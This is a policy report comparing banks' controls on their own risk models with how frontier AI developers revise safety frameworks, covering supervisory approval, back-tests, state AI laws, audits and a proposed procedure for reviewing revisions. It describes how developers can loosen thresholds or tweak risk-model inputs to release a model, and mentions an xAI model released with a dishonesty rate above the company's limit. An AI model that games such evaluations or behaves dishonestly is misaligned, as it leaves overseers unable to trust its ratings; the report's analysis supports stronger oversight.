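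The German banks underestimated risk most for the safest borrowers, and the American banks for riskier ones. Both papers explain this by the shape of the same capital formula, which rises steeply at low default probabilities and then flattens. Behn and colleagues reason that a small cut in the estimated probability saves a lot of capital for safe borrowers, while Plosser and Santos reason that a bank needs a bigger cut for risky borrowers to save the same amount. Because the same explanation fits opposite results, these patterns are weak evidence that banks lowered their estimates to save capital. The link between the estimates and each bank's need for capital is stronger evidence.

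None of these studies could show from a single loan that a bank had biased its estimate. Banks also disagree about borrowers for ordinary reasons. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links the disagreement to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives. The researchers could detect bias only because they had thousands of estimates and could check whether the errors lined up with the banks' financial incentives.

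### Prior approval

German banks produced these underestimates even though a supervisor had approved every model. Before applying for approval, a bank had to have used the model internally for at least three years. It also had to submit a plan stating which portfolios it would move to the approved models and when. Once a portfolio had moved, the bank could not move it back or take individual loans out. This rule prevented the kind of sorting by capital charge that Hagan proposed at JPMorgan.

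Many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, so supervisors can't examine every later change and need a definition of a material one. Under a 2014 European Union regulation, a bank needs permission for a change to a loan model if the change is on a list of important types, such as a new definition of default. It also needs permission if the change lowers risk-weighted assets by at least 15% for the loans the model covers, or by at least 1.5% for all the bank's lending. If the reduction for the covered loans is smaller but still at least 5%, the bank must notify the supervisor in advance. The numerical tests apply only to reductions, which is sensible because the usual concern is that banks hold too little capital.

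The regulation also forbids banks from splitting one material change into several smaller ones. But five distinct improvements that each lower the figure by 4% would together lower it by more than 18%, and none would reach the 5% or 15% limit. A cumulative limit, measured from the last version the supervisor approved, would close this gap.

Approval also depends on supervisors' capacity to review models. German supervisors handled applications roughly in the order they arrived and did not have the staff to examine all the models at once. Approval works only if banks ask for it, and the Senate subcommittee found that JPMorgan had not done so for its 2012 model.

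### Independent validation

Between supervisors' visits, banks are supposed to have people other than a model's developers check it. In the United States, the main guidance on this was SR 11-7, issued in 2011, until regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the model changed.

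Validators examine a model's assumptions, data and construction, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes, generally before the bank first uses the model. The guidance allows an exception for an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use. The exception is reasonable if a market changes overnight and the old model stops working, but a trading desk that has just exceeded its limit could also describe its need for a new model as urgent.

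The new guidance is not binding. The regulators write that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the same guidance, the agency also withdrew its model risk handbook for examiners. In 2025, the OCC had already told small banks that they did not have to validate their models every year.

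The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. In November 2026 the OCC published a separate framework for examining how banks use such systems, but it creates no new expectations, as Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains. Both documents concern banks' use of models, not the risk models that AI developers apply to their own systems.

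### Parallel runs

American banks that want to use internal loan models to calculate their capital requirements must first complete a parallel run, in which they calculate the new figures but remain under the general rules until the regulator approves the switch. A bank therefore can't benefit from a low estimate until the regulator has had a chance to compare it with the old one. JPMorgan skipped a similar comparison when it changed its value-at-risk model in 2012.

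A parallel run shows how much a new model changes the result, but not which model is right. If the new figure is 40% lower, either the old model overstated the risk or the new one understates it. Supervisors can ask the bank to explain the difference and, if they wait long enough, see which model predicts losses better.

### The 250-day back-test

Banks can test their models of trading risk within about a year. Under the Basel Committee's rules, a bank compares its 99% value at risk (VaR), the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days, with its actual result on each of the last 250 trading days. A day with a loss larger than the VaR is an exception, and a correct model should produce two or three. The Committee sorts banks into three bands by the number of exceptions. Under the original 1996 rules, a bank's capital for trading risk was usually at least three times its average VaR, and the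 multiplier rose with the exceptions. Later rules lowered the multipliers but kept the bands.

| Band | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier (1996 rules) | Chance if the model is correct | Chance if exceptions are twice as likely as they should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.02% | 3% |

The last two columns, which assume that exceptions on different days are independent, show that the test is lenient. A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should has a 44% chance of staying in the green band for the year. That is why the Committee left supervisors some discretion in the yellow band, where the exceptions may be due to a bad model or to chance. In the red band, supervisors presume that the model is at fault.

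Large errors show up much faster. If a bank's daily results follow a bell curve and its model reports half the correct VaR, the bank should expect about 31 exceptions a year, with about five in the first eight weeks. The bank's multiplier also rises automatically when its model performs poorly, so nobody has to prove what its staff intended.

Loan models take longer to test because each borrower provides only one result a year, default or no default, but a large bank has many borrowers. Suppose a bank has 10,000 borrowers with a stated default probability of 0.28%. It expects 28 defaults, but 38 occur. If the estimate were right and defaults were independent, a year that bad would happen only about once in 25 years. Two or three such years in a row would be strong evidence against the model. In practice, a recession causes many defaults at once, so one bad year is weaker evidence than this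 calculation suggests. German banks had to validate their models every year and adjust them if the estimates didn't match actual defaults, but the underestimates persisted until the data ended in 2012.

### The output floor

The newest control limits how much a bank can reduce its required capital by using its own models, whether or not those models are right. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* explains that a bank's total risk-weighted assets under its own models can't be less than 72.5% of what the standard approach would give.

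For a bank that held only loans like the €100 million one above, the standard requirement is €8 million and the floor is €5.8 million. An honest estimate of 0.38% gives €4.9 million and a lowered one of 0.28% gives €4.2 million. Both are below the floor, so lowering the estimate doesn't reduce the bank's €5.8 million requirement. If the bank's models gave €7 million, changing them could still reduce the requirement by up to €1.2 million. The floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank whose other loans are well above the floor could still benefit from lower estimates on loans like this one.

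The drawback of this protection is that a bank that lends only to very safe companies has to hold the same minimum capital as one with riskier borrowers, and may decide that safe lending doesn't pay. Regulators introduced internal models partly to avoid this problem. Behn and colleagues still think their results favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion, because a crude rule may work better than a precise one that supervisors can't enforce.

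In March 2026, American regulators went further by proposing to remove internal models for credit and operational risk from the capital rules for the largest banks, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). More detailed standard weights would replace them. Hogan Lovells' *Federal banking agencies issue long awaited Basel III endgame reproposal* reports that these banks would no longer have to calculate their requirements under two sets of rules. Banks could still use their own models for trading risk, but only with supervisory approval and for desks where the models are robust enough, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

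Banks won't necessarily hold more capital if regulators take away their models. According to Schroeder's October Reuters report, *Pourquoi les banques de Wall Street souhaitent que les démocrates soutiennent leur plan*, the proposal would reduce large banks' capital by about 4.8%. A 2023 plan would have raised it by 20%, but the banks persuaded members of Congress from both parties to press the Federal Reserve to revise that plan. If regulators set the weights, a bank can't lower its requirement by adjusting a model, but it can still lobby for lower weights, which at least happens partly in public. The rules were not yet final on 1 December 2026, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected a vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

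### Which controls would work for AI developers

A bank supervisor can check a risk model against thousands of loans and a standard formula. An AI developer's risk model is harder to check because each developer has its own, each assesses only a few AI models a year, and nobody has observed the catastrophes that the frameworks are meant to prevent. A bank that lowers a risk estimate by a tenth can hold a few percent less capital against that loan. An AI developer whose product is just over a threshold may be able to release it after an equally small revision, while a developer far from the threshold gains nothing. Gaming by an AI developer would therefore be rarer than the steady underestimates at German banks, but each case could matter much more.

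Of these controls, parallel runs would transfer best to AI. They don't require past catastrophes or a standard formula, and a developer has so few systems that it could assess each new one under both the old and new versions of its framework with little extra work. The American rule that the old requirements apply until the regulator approves the new ones is also worth copying. This rule matters more for AI than for banking, because there is unlikely to be a later record of losses showing which version was right.

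Prior approval would also work, but it needs a different definition of a material change. AI developers have no equivalent of risk-weighted assets, so the definition can't be based on a percentage. It would be better to count a change as material if it would move any model now in use or under assessment into a lower risk band, take it outside the framework or weaken the safeguards it needs. By this definition, xAI's treatment of its coding model and Anthropic's narrower security standard before Claude Opus 4 would both have needed approval. To catch a series of small changes, the reviewer should compare each new version with the last one it approved, not only with the current one. Finding a reviewer is the hard part, because most AI developers approve their own changes, whereas a bank supervisor can refuse permission.

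Independent validation would partly work for AI risk models. A validator could find a wrong formula like JPMorgan's, an assumption that the developer applied to its own model but not to a rival's, or a test result left out without a good reason, all without waiting for a catastrophe. But nobody can compare the final estimate of catastrophic harm with actual events. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends this comparison as a check on models that rely heavily on expert judgement, and AI risk models rely on expert judgement more than most.

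The back-test would not work for catastrophes, which are too rare to count. Developers could apply it only to frequent events that could lead to one, such as users getting past a filter.

The output floor is also a percentage of the result from a standard approach, which AI lacks. A rough substitute would be a simple public test that triggers a minimum set of safeguards regardless of the developer's own risk model. Anterola and colleagues propose such a rule for any model that completes a simulated network attack. The test wouldn't need to measure risk precisely, since standard bank weights don't either, but it would have to be hard for a developer to influence and maintained by somebody else. xAI, for example, set its own honesty limit, released a model that failed to meet it and later dropped the limit. Tests of AI models also become outdated quickly, as Cybench did, whereas the usual standard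 weight for company loans has hardly changed since 1988.

As one more check, based on Plosser and Santos's method, several developers and independent assessors could receive the same evidence about one model and each estimate its risk. Five or six estimates would be too few to prove bias, but a developer whose estimate was a tenth of everyone else's would have to explain why. Participants would need to submit their estimates before seeing the others', because Plosser and Santos warn that banks that expect a comparison may report what they think other banks will report. Developers with a competitor clause would also have a reason to overstate the risk of a rival's model.

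Plosser and Santos also noted that regulators had set no specific penalty for a poor credit model, and argued that misreporting has to cost a bank more than reporting accurately. The multiplier in the trading back-test achieves this to some extent. An AI developer that wrongly lowers its estimate of a rare catastrophe faces no comparable penalty unless the catastrophe happens, and by then a penalty is of little use.

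## What laws and auditors can check when a developer revises its framework

A bank supervisor can refuse a change to a risk model, but people outside an AI company can usually only compare the old text of its framework with the new one. What they learn depends on how much the company commits to in the text. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI assessed this for twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

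Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best commitment any company had made on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could score much higher by adopting one another's commitments. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept.

SaferAI graded what companies had written, so a company can score well while ignoring its framework. It is also easier for a company to make promises when its models are far from any threshold. G42 scored 90% for external audits, higher than any leading developer, and SaferAI acknowledges that companies behind the frontier may face less pressure to carry out their published commitments.

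### Commitments that weakened

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working, so it could score the old and new versions of each. xAI's February 2025 draft had committed the company to having outside testers attack its safeguards. In the August version, xAI only said that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, and this became "may notify".

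Google made other changes similar to the rewording of its cyber threshold. In Version 2.0, its threshold for AI research gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example, but Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Google had said it would update its safety cases as its testing and threat models changed, and now says it may update them if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers no longer know who reviews the decisions.

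SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. It accepts that some changes may reflect learning, or that a company might simplify its public text while improving its internal practice. But without a change log that gives reasons, outsiders can't tell an adaptation from a weaker commitment. SaferAI cites Anthropic's version 3.0 as evidence that a company can explain a major change at length.

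A change log is necessary, but published logs leave out the most useful information, which is what models the company was testing at the time and how the change affected them. Anthropic left this out when it narrowed its security standard in May 2025, as did Google when it allowed itself to update alert thresholds in April 2026.

### California's duty to publish and justify

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and comply with a framework that describes how the company sets its thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies safeguards and updates the framework.

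A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to comply with its own framework.

The law sets no minimum standard for the thresholds, so a developer can make its threshold more lenient without breaking the law if it publishes the new text with a reason and then follows that text. The law also does not define an adequate reason, so a sentence about improving clarity might be enough.

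Within the 30 days, a developer can also release a model before explaining the change that made the release possible. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. If the law had applied then, Anthropic could have waited until 22 days after the release to publish its justification.

The law is stricter when a developer breaks a rule that is still in its framework. xAI released its coding model in 2025 with a dishonesty rate far above the company's own limit. If it had done so in 2026, the attorney general could have sued, though xAI could have relied on its framework's exception for releases with large benefits.

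xAI removed that limit on 30 June 2026, when the law was in force. Dropping a numerical condition for release looks like a material modification, but xAI gave no reason for it in the new framework. Unless it published a justification elsewhere by the end of July, it is hard to see how xAI met the requirement.

The duty to justify changes covers only the document that serves as a company's framework under the law. If only OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts, the company could rewrite the High and Critical bands in its separate Preparedness Framework without having to give a public reason.

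A developer can also change its risk model without changing the framework. In the invented example of five attack stages, lowering the chance of success at each stage from 0.5 to 0.45 cut the estimated harm from $1.56 billion to $0.92 billion, under the $1 billion limit. When the developer releases the AI model, California requires it to publish a summary of its risk assessment and the result. It could publish the $0.92 billion estimate and leave out the earlier one.

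This might count as a "materially false or misleading statement", which the law forbids. JPMorgan's first-quarter VaR figure misled investors in much the same way. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company can easily use that defence when experts disagree about whether 0.45 is better than 0.5.

The employees who assess the risk are the most likely to know about such a change. California prohibits a company from retaliating against them for reporting to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Reporting a revision that was merely convenient for the company might therefore not be protected.

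An early draft of California's bill would have required annual third-party compliance audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the enacted law does not require them. A later Assembly analysis shows that amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

### Measurable tiers in the European code

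Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. By signing, they commit to dividing each major risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that their models have not reached. Whenever they update their framework, they have to log how and why it changed, with a version number and date. They also have to send the unredacted new text within five business days to the AI Office, which supervises these models.

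METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a measurable tier. A model reaches METR's cyber tier if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If a developer changed eight hours to twelve, anyone could see that the tier had become more lenient. A change to Google's phrase "severe scale" would be harder to judge. But METR points out that the code doesn't prescribe these tiers, so developers can choose others.

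METR's example also covers changes to the risk model. It requires the developer to repeat its full risk assessment if it materially changes the assumptions behind its decision to accept a risk. Changing 0.5 to 0.45 would count as a material change because it reverses the result.

A developer that weakens its framework and then follows it could still violate European law, because the AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, whatever their own frameworks permit. In principle, the AI Office could conclude that a developer had followed its new framework and still failed to reduce the risk enough. But the Office would have to decide how much mitigation is enough, using the same uncertain estimates as the developer.

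The European rules give the public less information than they give the AI Office. In METR's example, developers publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only "as necessary". Outside researchers may therefore never see a change log that the Office reads in full.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" that specified their protections and testing procedures. An amendment replaced that protocol with a framework like California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change, as California does, and the penalty can reach $3 million for repeat violations.

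A developer can therefore weaken its framework and follow the new version without breaking New York's law either. New York's law differs from California's mainly by creating an office within the state's financial services department to implement it. The office can make rules (Pozza, Scott and White 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). It might use this power to specify what a justification for a revision must contain, but nobody has tested how far the power extends.

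The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, repeats the duty to justify changes and also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Both requirements start in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the act the first American law to require such audits.

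Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An Illinois auditor could check whether the developer published and justified each material change on time, and whether it followed the version in force on each date. The second check would catch a company that applied a new threshold before adopting it. The audit report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. Latham & Watkins suggest that these controls could include a procedure for managing changes to the framework. If they do, the auditor could ask who approved a revision and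 whether they had seen the test results.

But the audit covers compliance with the law, and the law allows a developer to weaken its thresholds. An auditor could report that a developer had weakened its cyber threshold two days after a model failed it, and still conclude that the developer had complied.

| Rule | Duty when the framework changes | Outside check | Does weakening the framework and then following it break the law? |
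|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | None required | No |
| EU code, for companies that sign | Add a change log and send the text to the AI Office within five business days | AI Office | Possibly, if the remaining safeguards are inadequate |
| New York, from January 2027 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | None required | No |
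| Illinois, from January 2028 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Annual independent audit | No |

### Outside auditors and evaluators in 2026

Until the Illinois requirement starts, outside audits in the United States depend on what developers agree to. In SaferAI's assessment, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic had committed to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

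In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored its auditor would face only public criticism.

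Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see a change to a risk model while the company is making it, whereas an annual auditor might learn of it months after the release.

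METR investigated inside Anthropic and reached a less favourable estimate than the company's own, but Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence METR could publish. METR was also investigating how fast AI was progressing, not whether Anthropic had good reasons for changing its framework.

### An audit procedure for revisions

To tell whether a revision was a correction, an auditor would need more than these laws require. The following procedure combines rules from banking and AI law with some original suggestions. No company or regulator is known to use all of it.

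1. **Archive a dated version before testing.** The developer deposits its framework and risk model with the auditor, including every input value and the rules for admitting test results. The European code already requires version numbers and dates for frameworks. Extending this to the risk model is an original suggestion. If the contents are too sensitive to hand over, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor can later check that the file is the original.

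2. **Log every change, with its reason and its effect on current systems.** The state laws and the European code require reasons, at least for changes to the framework. The original part is a list of every model in use or under assessment, with its risk band before and after the change. The log should also record which test results the people proposing the change had seen.

3. **Run the old and new versions in parallel.** The developer assesses the same model under both, as American banks must do with new loan models.

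4. **Have outsiders re-estimate the key inputs without seeing the result.** They receive the evidence for each input, but not the developer's old or new value, the limit or the estimated harm. Koessler and colleagues' proposal for separate assessors is a partial precedent, but using blind estimates to check a revision is an original suggestion.

5. **Delay any loosening that would release a pending model.** The old version applies to that model until at least 30 days after the developer publishes the change, its reason and the outsiders' estimates. Banks similarly remain under the old capital rules until a regulator approves the switch. The 30 days are an original choice, which would put the justification before the release instead of after it. Changes that make the rules stricter apply immediately.

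6. **Require board approval.** Anthropic's board already approves changes to its policy. The board should receive the log, both results and the outsiders' estimates, and record its reasons if it overrules the outsiders.

7. **Publish both bands.** When the developer releases the model, it publishes the band under each version and states whether the revision decided the outcome. Google came close by publishing Gemini 3 Pro's scores on its old and new cyber tests, but no law requires a developer to publish both bands.

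Outsiders can estimate only a few inputs, so the auditor has to choose the ones that matter most. The auditor can find these by varying each input within its plausible range and seeing which ones move the model into a different band.

### The procedure applied to one changed number

Suppose the invented developer archives its risk model in March with a value of 0.5 for each of the five stages. In May it tests a new AI model, estimates $1.56 billion of added harm and places the model in the High band. In June its experts propose lowering the value to 0.45.

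According to the log, the experts had seen the May estimate, and the change would take one pending model out of the High band. In the parallel run, changing this value alone brings the estimate under the limit. The auditor now knows that the release depends on the revision, but not whether 0.45 is the better value.

The auditor then gives the evidence to five outside experts. Their average values for a stage are 0.42, 0.48, 0.50, 0.53 and 0.57. If each expert's value applied to all five stages, the estimated harm would range from $0.65 billion to $3 billion, and four of the five estimates would exceed the limit. The developer's 0.45 isn't absurd, since it is within the experts' range, but the board should keep the old value of 0.5 because the experts' estimates give no reason to prefer 0.45.

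Suppose instead that the developer has obtained records of 400 attempts to pass stages like these, and attackers succeeded in 180 of them, or 45%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 50%. This is evidence that 0.5 was too high, so the board should accept the new value.

It is much weaker evidence that the AI model is under the limit, because the estimated harm across that interval runs from about $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. A stage probability of 0.457 is enough to reach the $1 billion limit, and the developer would need about 18,000 records with the same 45% success rate to be confident that the true probability was lower. The AI model passes after the 30 days if the developer's framework compares only the best estimate with the limit, but not if the framework requires the top of the interval to be under the limit.

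In either case the developer publishes both results, which are High under the March version and below High under the June version because one input changed. Readers who distrust the new records can decide how much to rely on the lower rating.

### Secrecy

Developers can object that a detailed log would help attackers. A list of which stages of a biological attack are hardest, and how much an AI model helps with each, is close to a plan for improving the attack. Competitors could also learn from the test methods in the log.

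The public doesn't need these details to learn that a revision changed a model's band. Illinois also lets a developer restrict its auditor's note-taking and require the auditor to work on the developer's premises. In all three states, a company that redacts a published document must keep the original for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what it removed and why.

The developer makes the redactions, however, and could remove an embarrassing finding along with a dangerous one. An auditor could limit this by publishing one sentence on whether the redactions hide anything that would change a reader's view of the revision. For biological weapons, the public would still have to trust the auditor, since nobody can publish the evidence safely.

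### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The Illinois rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest but let the developer choose its auditor each year. An auditor that criticises a developer may lose the contract, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on its findings, and there are few other potential clients. Individual auditors may also hope to work for the developers later. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience.

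The state could choose the auditor instead. Illinois and New York already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, and they could collect audit fees the same way. Developers would still pay, but an auditor's income would no longer depend on pleasing them. Until a state does this, a developer could appoint its auditor for a fixed term of several years and publish its reasons if it ends the contract early.

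MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Blind estimates would also reduce reliance on one firm, because a biased result would require several experts to lean the same way without knowing which answer the developer wanted.

### Slower correction of real errors

A 30-day delay is long in an industry where OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming its rating. If the old threshold was wrong, the delay keeps a safe and useful model from customers, including people who would use it to defend computer networks.

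The delay applies only to revisions that would loosen the rules for a model already under assessment. A developer that corrects its risk model before testing begins loses no time, so developers have a reason to look for errors early. During the delay, a developer can still make the model safer, or offer it to a small group of vetted customers if the old version of the framework permits that.

A faster procedure would be reasonable for plain mistakes. An outsider could confirm within a day that a formula divides by the wrong number. Before approving the correction, the outsider should look for similar mistakes that understate the risk. A disagreement over whether a probability is 0.5 or 0.45 shouldn't qualify for the faster procedure, because it is a matter of judgement.

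Some good revisions would still take longer. That delay is worth accepting when the revision determines whether a potentially dangerous model is released, because the developer can release a model a month late but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

### Vague thresholds

The most serious objection is that audits could make frameworks worse. The three state laws penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, and a precise promise is much easier to break than a vague one. An attorney general could easily prove that a model had exceeded xAI's old 50% limit, but would find it far harder to prove that xAI had misapplied the "overall judgment" it has relied on since June 2026. There is no evidence that xAI dropped its numbers to avoid penalties, but any developer's lawyers could recommend doing so.

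Treating the removal of a number as a loosening would partly address this problem. Under the procedure above, a developer that replaced "tenfold" with "severe" would have to show which band each current model falls in under the new wording. If the auditor couldn't reproduce that rating from the text and the evidence, the old band would still apply.

If a developer's framework was vague from the start, an auditor has no precise old version to compare with the revised one. The auditor could still report publicly that the threshold was too vague to check. That would embarrass some companies but wouldn't oblige any of them to change.

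The law therefore needs to set a minimum level of precision for frameworks. The European code's requirement for measurable tiers is the closest existing model, and New York's new office might be able to require something similar. A state could also reduce the incentive to be vague by setting lower penalties for a developer that misses a precise threshold and promptly discloses the miss than for one whose threshold nobody can check.
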